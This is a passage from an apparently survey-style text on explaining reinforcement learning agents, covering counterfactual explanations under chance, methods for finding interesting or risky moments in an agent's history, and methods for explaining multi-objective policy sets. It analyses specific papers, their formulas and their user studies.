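This is easy at the junction, because the upper route has no ice and the noise makes no difference there. The agent would have scored 40 on the upper route, instead of the 26 it got after a slip or the 46 it got after a safe crossing.

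Outside events are also fairly simple to handle if the agent does not influence them. A crate that fell onto the short route at noon would still have fallen if the agent had gone up, so we keep it fixed with the rest of the noise.

The difficulty begins when both alternatives involve chance. Suppose the agent can cross either of two icy tiles. It slips on tile A 10% of the time and on tile B 20%. It crosses A safely, and we want to know whether it would have slipped on B.

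In one model, the agent slips on tile A if a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 is below 0.1, and on tile B if the same $u$ is below 0.2. The agent crossed A safely, so $u$ was at least 0.1, and the probability that it would have slipped on B is $0.1/0.9$, or about 11%. If each tile has its own independent number, crossing A safely doesn't affect the probability of slipping on B, which remains 20%. A third model uses one number for both tiles but makes the agent slip on B if $u$ is above 0.8, which gives a probability of $0.2/0.9$, or about 22%.

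| Noise model | Chance of a slip on B after a safe crossing of A | Chance of a slip on B after a slip on A |
|---|---|---|
| Shared number, both slips at the low end | 11% | 100% |
| Independent numbers | 20% | 20% |
| Shared number, slips at opposite ends | 22% | 0% |

All three models give a 10% chance of slipping on A and a 20% chance on B. No number of test runs can distinguish them, because the agent never crosses both tiles at the same moment, so the transition probabilities don't determine the answer. Knowing what causes the slips may help. The shared number is the better model if most slips happen because the robot's wheels are wet that day, and independent numbers are better if slips depend on small cracks in each tile.

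Using a simulator still requires the decision. Resetting it and drawing a new random number assumes that the tiles are independent. Reusing the old number gives 11% or 22%, depending on whether the programmer wrote "slip if below 0.2" or "slip if above 0.8", a choice that probably nobody thought of as a causal assumption.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a general rule for making this choice. Their model gives every possible outcome $i$ its own noise value $g_i$, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and selects

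$$\arg\max_i \big(\log p_i + g_i\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, a program infers the likely values of $g_i$ from the observed outcome, replaces each $p_i$ with its value under the other action, and selects again. With only two outcomes, the rule gives the same answers as the shared number in the first row of the table, so the chance of a slip on B is 11%.

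The justification for the model is that it satisfies a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome $i$ happened, another outcome $j$ could have happened instead only if the change of action multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. Suppose a robot on tile A goes straight 80% of the time and slides left or right 10% of the time each. On tile B, it goes straight 60% of the time, slides left 10% and slides right 30%. If the robot slid left on A, the model rules out that it would have gone straight on B, because B makes going straight less likely and leaves the chance of sliding left unchanged. It could have slid right, since that is three times as likely on B as on A. The model gives a probability of 83% that it would still have slid left on B and 17% that it would have slid right.

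Stability is a sensible requirement, but it's an assumption about causes that transition data can't confirm. Other noise models also satisfy it, yet give different counterfactual probabilities when there are three or more outcomes. Oberst and Sontag applied their model to simulated sepsis patients, comparing what happened to each patient with what would have happened under a learned treatment policy. Doctors could use such comparisons to find cases where the predicted improvement is suspiciously large.

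Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, built explanations on the same model. They start from a recorded sequence of states and actions and look for a sequence that differs in at most $k$ actions and would have led to a better outcome. Their algorithm finds the best such sequence in polynomial time using dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by combining the solutions of shorter ones. They tested it on synthetic data and records of cognitive behavioral therapy.

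With $k = 1$, the explanation would be that going up would have scored 14 points more if the agent slipped at the junction, and that no change would have helped if it didn't. Both are correct, but neither gives the agent's reason for going right, because it could not know the noise in advance. Over ten typical runs, going right earns 440 points, compared with 400 for going up. A developer who asked for explanations only after slips would conclude that the agent should always go up, and changing it to do so would make it worse.

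### Searching an agent's history for risk and surprise

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, developed a program that searches an agent's whole history for situations to show users, rather than starting with a run that somebody already wants explained. Several of its measures concern chance or surprise.

To find uncertain transitions, the program counts which states followed each action and calculates how evenly the outcomes are spread:

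$$\xi = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible outcomes. The result is 0 if the same outcome always follows and 1 if all are equally likely. In their experiment, Sequeira and Gervasio counted a transition as uncertain if it scored at least 0.9. With two outcomes, a 10% chance of a slip scores 0.47 and a 30% chance scores 0.88. The program would miss the ice in both cases, even if the chance of slipping was high enough to change the agent's choice. This is because the measure captures how hard an outcome is to predict, and when accidents are rare, the outcome is easy to predict.

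Another measure identifies risky situations, where an action may lead to much better or much worse states, by comparing the values of the possible next states. At the junction, a slip loses the agent 20 points but leaves it where it would have been anyway, so the next state has the same value with or without the slip. The program would not detect this risk unless the designer added a "just slipped" state that carried the penalty.

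The program looks for two kinds of contradiction that could surprise the user. The first occurs when the action with the highest immediate reward differs from the one with the highest long-term value. An observer who sees only the rewards will expect the wrong action, so the program can identify that action as the foil without waiting for a question. It can then explain the agent's choice by showing the subgoal that justifies giving up the larger immediate reward. To find the second kind, the program needs a list of goals from the designer. It finds the situations that the agent values more than any it could reach in the next step, and reports those missing from the list.

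They tried this on three agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then jump across logs in a river to reach a lilypad. The penalty for dying in the river was the standard 200 points for two agents and 10,000 for the third, twice the reward for reaching a lilypad. The program found no unexpected goals for the first two agents. All three of the third agent's goals were unexpected, and the best of them was a position on dry land with water ahead and a car behind.

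This is a useful warning that something has gone wrong with the agent, but the program doesn't connect it with the event the agent is avoiding, so a developer still has to discover that drowning is the reason. Sequeira and Gervasio point out that the situations it selects help people interpret behavior but are not explanations.

Their user study did not include the contradictions or the measures of risk, but it has a lesson for anyone who wants to explain rare events. Participants watched short clips of all three agents and judged their abilities, and the researchers analyzed the answers of 77 people. They measured how far people's view of the agents' relative abilities was from the truth, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1:

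| Clips shown | Which agents can reach advanced levels? | Which agents need help? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |

People who saw only rare situations correctly judged who needed help but were badly wrong about who played well. Similarly, a viewer who sees a clip of one slip may not realize that nine crossings in ten are safe.

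### Danger as the reason for a detour

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) came closer to giving an event as a reason in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a robot takes the long way round a wall and the user asks why it didn't go up. The explanation is, "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

To produce such sentences, they train an extra model for each source of reward alongside the agent. They call these models influence predictors. The predictor for source $c$ learns from

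$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

where $r^c$ is the part of the reward that comes from that source. Taking the absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so $U_c$ measures how strongly the source affects a state, whether for good or ill. When the user proposes an action, a simulator produces the agent's own path and the path that would follow from the proposal. The program averages each influence along both paths, and a template turns the differences into words.

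The formula resembles the one for reward components. Because it takes a maximum, each predictor's value is calculated as if every later action will be the one that leads to the most of its own source. When the source is a danger, such as the stairs, this means the agent is assumed to head straight for it. With a penalty of 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, a tile from which the agent could fall with its third step has an influence of about 0.90, even if the trained agent would never take those steps. The predictor therefore measures how near the danger is, not the probability of an accident.

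In a grid where each action always has the same result, an agent that always chooses the best action can walk past the stairs without falling, so the risk of falling is no reason for a detour. An agent that sometimes acted at random while it learned may have fallen often enough to avoid the area. The explanation fits this second agent better, but the method gives the same one for both. Averaging along the path also causes a problem, because a route past the stairs gets a lower average if it then continues down a long empty corridor.

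Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked the explanations' faithfulness by using the predictors to guess the agent's actions. Subtracting the negative influence from the positive one gave the right action 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the influences was right 76% of the time. When at least one influence was above 0.1, agreement rose to 83%. So the explanations are most reliable near goals and dangers, where people are also likely to ask for them.

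They also ran a study with 81 people, about 20 in each of four groups. Participants watched an agent reach a goal in a small room with colored objects, some of them dangerous, and had to predict whether it would go up or down. The researchers arranged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong and had something to learn. The table shows how many participants then got both remaining predictions right.

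| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 86% |
| Average action values of the two paths | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The task also favored sentences that mention objects, since anyone who had learned which color was dangerous could work out the rest. It fairly tests whether people benefit from hearing about a danger, but not whether they can understand a probability, because the danger in this room was certain for anyone who stepped on it.

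### Counterfactuals that hold up under chance

Chance can also spoil an explanation after a user has received it. A loan applicant may do everything that a counterfactual explanation recommends, only to find that the bank has changed its conditions. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, designed a method that prefers advice likely to work. Given a state $x$ and a foil $a'$, it looks for a sequence of actions $A$ that takes the agent to a new state in which it would choose the foil. It judges each sequence by three properties:

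- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, so fewer is better.
- Fidelity depends on how likely the agent's own policy is to take those actions.
- Stochastic certainty is the probability that the agent will choose the foil once it has carried out the sequence, whatever else has changed in the meantime.

A tree search tries many sequences and returns the one with the best weighted combination of three terms. Anyone implementing it has to work out the correct signs, because the paper gives all three weights as −1 and defines the certainty term as a probability of failure in one formula and a probability of success in another.

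In one test environment, a 5 × 5 grid, the agent has to shoot a dragon. It needs a clear line of fire, but trees and walls in the middle column can grow back after the agent removes them. A user might ask why the agent isn't shooting. Chopping down a tree would take one step, but the shot would then be possible only 60% of the time. Walking around the tree takes three steps and works 95% of the time. If we divide the number of steps by the search's limit of 20 and add the chance of failure, chopping scores $0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45$ and walking scores $0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20$. If both options have equal fidelity, the method would recommend walking because its score is lower.

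The program estimates certainty from only 10 simulations of each sequence. An obstacle that appears 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of not appearing in any of them, so the method can easily treat a small risk as no risk.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with the earlier method by Huber and colleagues, which alters the features of a state without accounting for how to reach the altered state. In the dragon game, the agent chose the foil in all of RACCER's counterfactual states but in only 58% of the earlier method's. RACCER found a counterfactual for 75% of the questions, while the earlier method always produced one. Most of RACCER's failures concerned actions a well-trained agent would never take. RACCER's advantage in certainty scores was even larger, at least partly because the researchers gave the worst possible score to any state they could not reach from the original one.

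In a study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the other group (p = 0.0185). They were no better than the other group at telling a thrifty agent from a hasty one, and both groups did barely better than chance. They also didn't rate the explanations as significantly more actionable or reliable, although the method is meant to improve these qualities.

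RACCER takes chance into account but doesn't give it as a reason for the action. The user sees a state in which the agent would shoot, and the trees that might grow back affect only which state the program selects. At the junction, RACCER would find no reachable state in which the agent would choose "up", because no sequence of moves changes how slippery the ice is. Gajcin (2023) left explanations that use causes other than state features, such as outside events, to future work in a doctoral paper from the same year, *Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

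*ACTER* (2024) looks for changes to an agent's actions that would have prevented a failure, such as a highway crash. It offers several different options so that users can pick the correction they prefer. Here the failure is the event being explained, and the explanation consists of actions. The researchers also ran a user study on a highway driving task, comparing these action sequences with explanations that give no advice, to test whether the sequences help people diagnose and correct a failure. They did so because counterfactual advice may have given people false confidence in earlier studies of classifiers. This concern is stronger for driving, because a maneuver that would have prevented one crash may cause others in different traffic.

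*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, from August 2026, applies these methods to a task with constant outside events. It introduces a software library called EARL and uses it on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing system, where an agent moves bikes among five stations to prevent shortages while demand varies with the time, place and weather. The library includes the original RACCER and two faster versions. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead the agent to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for changes to its past actions that would have done so.

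The researchers generated explanations for 100 states. The original method took about 191 seconds for each, RACCER-Advance 35 and RACCER-Rewind 71. All the counterfactuals from these three methods obeyed basic rules, such as not storing more bikes at a station than it can hold, while 18% of those from a version of Huber and colleagues' method broke them. The evaluation covers speed, similarity, plausibility and diversity, but not how often a counterfactual still holds when demand changes, which stochastic certainty was introduced to measure.

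Rerunning the past raises the same problem as the two icy tiles. Suppose the agent would now make a different transfer if it had sent five more bikes to station S3 an hour ago. If the simulator draws new customers for that hour, the new customers may have changed the decision, rather than the five bikes. Looking for alternatives that work across many simulations makes this mistake less likely, but the resulting explanation still describes a typical hour instead of the one the user remembers. To explain that hour, the program would have to rerun it with the customers who actually came.

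An explanation by events would keep the transfers the same and change the customers or the weather. The agent's 38 state features include the climate and whether the day is a holiday, so a program could replace rain with sunshine and check whether the agent still makes the same transfer. RACCER searches only through the agent's own actions, which cannot change the weather.

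## Explaining a set of policies with different trade-offs

Researchers build many multi-objective agents so that users can change which objectives the agent prioritizes. Training produces a set of Pareto-optimal policies, and the user selects one by stating preference weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* argues for this approach because, if a developer adds the objectives together before training, responsibility for the trade-offs passes from the people with a stake in them to the developer.

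A user can ask two kinds of questions about an agent that has a set of policies. "Why this policy rather than another one in the set?" is about the selection, so the answer depends on the weights on the objectives and on what the other policies would achieve. "Why right rather than up?" is about a single action, with the weights already fixed. If a passenger finds a self-driving car too slow, the car may be following the wrong policy for that passenger, or it may be following a suitable one in heavy traffic. The passenger would need a different explanation in each case.

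### Why this policy

With linear weights, the policy question has a short answer. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, prove that if the set of policies is fixed, no mixture of them beats the single policy with the highest weighted return:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$$

The weighted return of a mixture is an average of its members' weighted returns, so it can't exceed that of the best member. A program can therefore explain why the agent uses $\pi$ rather than $\pi'$ by listing the entries of $\mathbf{V}^{\pi} - \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}$, each multiplied by its weight. This works like a reward difference explanation, but for whole policies.

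How well the weights explain the choice of policy depends on how the objectives conflict. If the objectives are aligned, one policy is best under every weighting, so citing the weights explains nothing. If the best available trade-offs lie on a straight line, the two extreme policies are enough to cover every weighting, and the best policy switches from one to the other at a single ratio of weights. If the trade-offs lie on a curve that bulges outward, policies between the extremes become best at intermediate weights.

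A jump also means that many weightings lead to the same behavior. The junction agent goes right whether safety counts half as much as time or twice as much, so an observer can't work out its weights from its route. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same effect with an algorithm that inferred people's priorities from their preferences. In some cases, the algorithm learned two distinct sets of priorities that led to the same policy.

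### The weight at which an action flips

For the action question, let $a$ be the fact and $b$ the foil, and take the difference in value on each objective before applying any weights:

$$d_i = Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,b)$$

The agent prefers $a$ as long as

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d} = \sum_i w_i d_i > 0$$

and its preference flips when this sum changes sign. If we hold every weight except $w_j$ fixed, the sum reaches zero at

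$$w_j^{*} = -\frac{1}{d_j}\sum_{i \neq j} w_i d_i$$

At the junction, subtracting "up" from "right" gives $\mathbf{d} = (0, 6, -2)$ for the lock, time and safety. The weighted sum is $6w_t - 2w_s$, which, as before, is negative when safety weighs more than three times as much as time.

If no entry of $\mathbf{d}$ were negative, no positive weights could make the agent prefer the foil, because the foil would not be better on any objective. If there are other actions, the foil also has to beat each of them under the new weights.

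Only the ratio of the weights matters, so there are many ways to describe the same change. The nearest point on the boundary by ordinary distance is

$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2}\,\mathbf{d}$$

which, if all the weights start at 1, gives a time weight of 0.4 and a safety weight of 1.2. "Three times as much" is easier to understand. With several conflicting objectives, though, no single ratio describes the boundary, and a program has to decide which weights to change.

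### When new weights change later behavior

The calculation assumes that after taking $b$, the agent follows its current policy, which it learned under the old weights. If the user raises the safety weight and the agent learns a new policy, it will act more cautiously from then on, not just at this junction.

This makes no difference in the original maze, where the agent has no choices left after the junction. But suppose the upper route divides into a dry branch, which takes 10 steps in total, and an icy one, which takes 7 and has a 10% chance of a slip. With equal weights, an agent that went up would take the icy branch, for a total penalty of 9 instead of 10. According to the learned values, "up" is therefore slower than "right" and no safer, with $\mathbf{d} = (0, 3, 0)$. The formula then implies that no safety weight would make the agent go up, even though going up and taking the dry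 branch is the best policy once safety weighs more than three times as much as time.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the upper route is as before, but the agent can walk around the ice on the short route by taking three extra steps. With equal weights, the agent crosses the ice, and the formula again predicts that it will go up when the ratio passes 3. But once the ratio passes 1.5, the best policy is to go right and walk around the ice. This route takes 7 steps and has no risk, so the agent never has a reason to go up.

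| Maze | Formula predicts "up" | New policy goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Original | above a ratio of 3 | above a ratio of 3 |
| Icy shortcut on the upper route | never | above a ratio of 3 |
| Dry detour on the short route | above a ratio of 3 | never |

An agent with a set of policies can avoid some of these mistakes. For each action, a program can look up the best weighted value that any policy in the set offers:

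$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If the set contains a policy that takes the dry branch, comparing these maxima gives the correct ratio of 3 in the second maze. Otherwise, someone has to train a policy for the new weights and see what it does. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) warn in *Objective-Behavior Alignment* that even small changes in the weights can lead to drastically different behavior after retraining.

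### Preferences that are not linear

A user may want the agent to reach the lock within 12 steps of setting out and, within that limit, to slip as rarely as possible. From the junction, "up" takes 10 steps to reach the lock and causes fewer slips than "right". If the agent arrives at the junction after 1 step, it should go up, because it will reach the lock after 11 steps in total. If it arrives after 5 steps, going up would take 15 in total, so it should go right. The correct action changes even though the preferences and $\mathbf{d}$ stay the same, so the explanation has to include the number of steps the agent has already taken.

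One solution is to add running totals of the rewards to the state. The agent then needs to know its rewards even after training ends, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states in its title. A counterfactual explanation is still possible, but it has to change the limit instead of a weight. For example, the agent that arrives after 5 steps would have gone up if the limit had been 15.

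Because slips happen by chance, "lose no more than 10 points to slips" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the average over many trips or to every single trip. "Right" loses 20 points on one trip in ten, so it meets the limit on average, with a loss of 2 points, but breaks it on some trips. An explanation must therefore state which meaning the agent used. Linear weights avoid this problem because averaging before or after applying them gives the same result.

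The agent may also fail to learn what the user asked for. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) tested this in Space Traders, a task in which chance affects the outcome. Standard multi-objective Q-learning ended with the desired policy in 1 of 20 runs. With a constant learning rate, a version that learned values for whole policies instead of single actions succeeded in 14 of 20. In the standard method's other 19 runs, an explanation that the agent's policy best satisfied the stated preferences would have been false.

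### Finding a policy in a large set

Before asking why one policy is better than another, a user has to find out what the set contains. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group similar policies so that people don't have to examine each one. They describe every policy in two ways. One description is its expected return on each objective. The other is a list of five important states, which they find with HIGHLIGHTS by running the policy 50 times and measuring the gap between the best and worst action values in each state:

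$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A clustering algorithm then searches for groups of policies that are compact and well separated in both descriptions. Since a grouping that is good by returns may be poor by behavior, the algorithm produces several groupings that balance the two differently. The user chooses a grouping and can then look at one typical policy from each group.

In the highway task that Osika and colleagues examined in detail, the car had to drive fast, keep to the right and avoid collisions. Training produced 12 policies, all of which avoided collisions well, so the remaining trade-off was between speed and keeping right. Grouping the policies by their returns matched grouping them by their behavior little better than chance. For example, three fast policies had similar returns, but in the videos two of them overtook flexibly while the third stayed far behind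 the car in front.

They also compared their algorithm with a standard one that clusters by returns and by behavior separately. They scored each algorithm on how well its groupings cover the possible balances between returns and behavior, where a higher score is better.

| Environment | Both descriptions together | Each description separately |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Reacher | 2.46 | 2.42 |
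| Minecart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

The advantage is substantial only for the lunar lander, which appears in the results but not in the paper's list of test environments, where there is a mountain car instead. The description of behavior is also rather crude. The distance formula compares the policies' important states in order, so two policies with the same five states in a different order would look different. Osika and colleagues left user studies for later. Sukkerd and colleagues had shown that people judge a robot's plan better when they see one to three alternatives, but this doesn't show that grouping policies would help someone choose among dozens.

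According to *TREX*, Tamura and Arai's 2024 method helps users find a policy that closely matches their stated preferences, using a penalty called "Mismatch" to measure the disparity between those preferences and the available policies. At the junction, for example, a user who doubles the safety weight still gets the policy that crosses the ice, because the ratio is below 3. A warning about this mismatch would help the user choose again, but to understand why doubling the weight had no effect, the user needs to know the ratio at which the policy changes.

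### Similar returns, different behavior

Mone and colleagues looked for pairs of policies that have similar returns but behave differently. They trained a neural network to turn the states and actions of a run into a short list of numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers, and averaged these lists over 50 runs of each policy. Unlike the method of Osika and colleagues, this doesn't require action values. A program then checks whether policies that are close in returns are also close in behavior.

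In one test, a submarine balances the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Mone and colleagues placed treasures on both sides of the starting point, so that policies with similar returns could go in opposite directions. Their two measures of how well neighborhoods in returns match neighborhoods in behavior were 0.51 and 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. When the treasures lay along a single curve, both measures were at least 0.99.

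For a simulated hopping robot with 160 policies, both measures were about 0.95, which suggests that returns are a good guide to behavior. But some pairs of neighboring policies stood out when the program plotted each pair separately. In one pair, one policy lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. The averages did not reflect such differences, which people could easily see in the videos.

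These differences limit what objectives can explain. If someone asks why the robot lunges rather than staying upright, the returns will show a small difference in the objectives, but no objective measures smooth movement. Mone and colleagues point out that their program can't determine whether such a difference matters, because that depends on the users. If a user would not accept a lunging robot, an objective is missing, and changing the existing weights may not fix the problem.

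A smaller set would also be easier to explain. Zhang and colleagues train a few policies together and assign each recorded run to the policy that scores best on it under the current weights. They tried sets of two to five policies on three simulated robots. Sets of three covered the trade-offs best for two of the robots, and a set of five did so for the third. A user could compare three policies directly, but a small set may leave out the trade-off the user wants.

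### Removing a behavior and retraining

The methods for choosing a policy don't show how the parts of its behavior serve each objective. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic investigate this by removing one kind of behavior from an agent's training data and seeing which returns change. The expert agent in their experiments is a neural network that takes the preference weights as an input. They analyze it separately for each set of weights:

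1. They record 25 runs of up to 500 steps. The agent takes a random action 5% of the time, which adds some variety.
2. They cut the runs into segments of 20 steps that overlap slightly, and use the expert's own network to turn each segment into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar segments. Each cluster is supposed to represent one kind of behavior, such as long leaps.
4. They train a smaller agent, the surrogate, to imitate the expert from all the segments. They then train further agents in the same way, leaving out one cluster each time.
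5. They compare each of these agents with the surrogate on every objective.

If $R_k^i$ is the surrogate's return on objective $i$ and $R_c^i$ is the return without cluster $c$, the relative change is

$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R_k^i - R_c^i}{R_k^i}$$

A positive value means that removing the cluster lowered the return. The clearest results come from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that should run fast and save energy. With equal weights, the returns were as follows (more is better for both objectives):

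| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Removing cluster 0 made the robot faster but less energy-efficient, so the behavior in that cluster must have saved energy but slowed the robot. This matches the videos, which show small, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer strides in the other two clusters. The paper's discussion section reverses this result, stating that cluster 0 increased speed and reduced efficiency.

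These figures can be used to answer a contrastive question, such as why the robot sometimes takes small hops rather than long strides. The hops save energy, but without them the surrogate gains 606 points of speed and loses only 316 points of energy saving. If the weights apply directly to these returns, the hops are worthwhile only when energy weighs more than 1.9 times as much as speed. With equal weights, the surrogate would do better without the hops, so it would be false to say that the robot hops because this best balances the user's preferences.

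### How far to trust the scores

To rank the clusters, Rajapakse and colleagues calculate a reward attribution score. They want it to be high when removing a cluster improves one objective and harms the other, because a fall in both might only mean that the remaining training data was poor. The printed formula contains the first objective twice:

$$RAS(c) = \big|\,w_1\,\Delta R^1 - w_2\,\Delta R^1\,\big|$$

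With equal weights, this would always be zero. The second term should presumably be $w_2\,\Delta R^2$, which matches the scores for the other two robots, Ant and Swimmer. The HalfCheetah scores appear to leave out the weights. Cluster 0's published score of 0.488 is the sum of a 34.0% gain and a 14.8% loss, and with the weights it would be 0.244. The highest Swimmer score, 0.363, therefore looks lower than HalfCheetah's but is higher when both include the weights.

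Even the corrected formula doesn't work as intended, because it measures any difference between the two weighted changes, including a difference between two losses. The highest Ant score, 0.418, belongs to a cluster whose removal reduced both returns, one by 15% and the other by 61%. A high score is therefore not enough to conclude that a cluster affects the trade-off without checking the separate returns.

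The surrogate is another source of error, because the explanations describe an imitation of the expert. In one Swimmer setting, the expert's distance return was 51 and the surrogate's was 70, a gap of about 18 points. This gap was almost as large as the biggest change in distance return from removing a cluster, which was about 19 points. The tables also give only one figure per agent and do not show how much the returns would vary if training were repeated. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the gap between expert and surrogate. They checked the clusters by watching videos themselves and did not run a user study.

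Leaving out one cluster at a time can also hide an important behavior. If two clusters contain similar strides, removing either may have little effect because the agent can learn the same strides from the other. In the HalfCheetah setting that favored speed, the algorithm found six clusters, and no removal changed either return by more than 5%. This could mean that no single behavior mattered much, or that the clusters overlapped.

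Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for training data in general. They remove random combinations of items, rather than one item at a time, and estimate how well the agent would perform without each combination. They then fit a model that allows items to strengthen or cancel each other's effects. In a synthetic task designed to contain such interactions, the model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true effects, compared with at most 0.16 for earlier methods. In two standard benchmarks, the correlation improved much less over the best earlier method, from 0.37 to 0.41 and from 0.71 to 0.80. They used the results to select training data, not to explain an agent to people, but the same approach could test whether clusters in *TREX* can substitute for one another.

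### Open problems

*TREX* cites *Explainable multi-objective reinforcement learning: challenges and considerations* (Rosero and Dusparic, 2025) for its claim that little research exists on explaining multi-objective agents. A doctoral research plan, *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rosero, 2025), lists the main open questions. Researchers need ways to explain each objective's role together with the overall trade-off, to handle many objectives, and to explain the causes of a trade-off as well as its size. They also need to account for preferences that change over time and let users refine their preferences after seeing an explanation.

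When preferences change, the flip calculation becomes more useful because users will want to know what a new weight would do, but less reliable because the new weight may also change later behavior. Training could make these effects easier to predict. *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to train policies so that, within a limited region, a linear map connects their internal parameters with their returns. This could help explain how neighboring policies differ on each objective, but users still couldn't tell from the returns whether a robot lunges or stays upright.

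Rosero also asks how researchers should evaluate these explanations. Coverage, a common measure, may need separate versions for states and for objectives. Researchers could test the flip calculation directly by retraining the agent with weights just above and just below the predicted one and checking whether its action changes.
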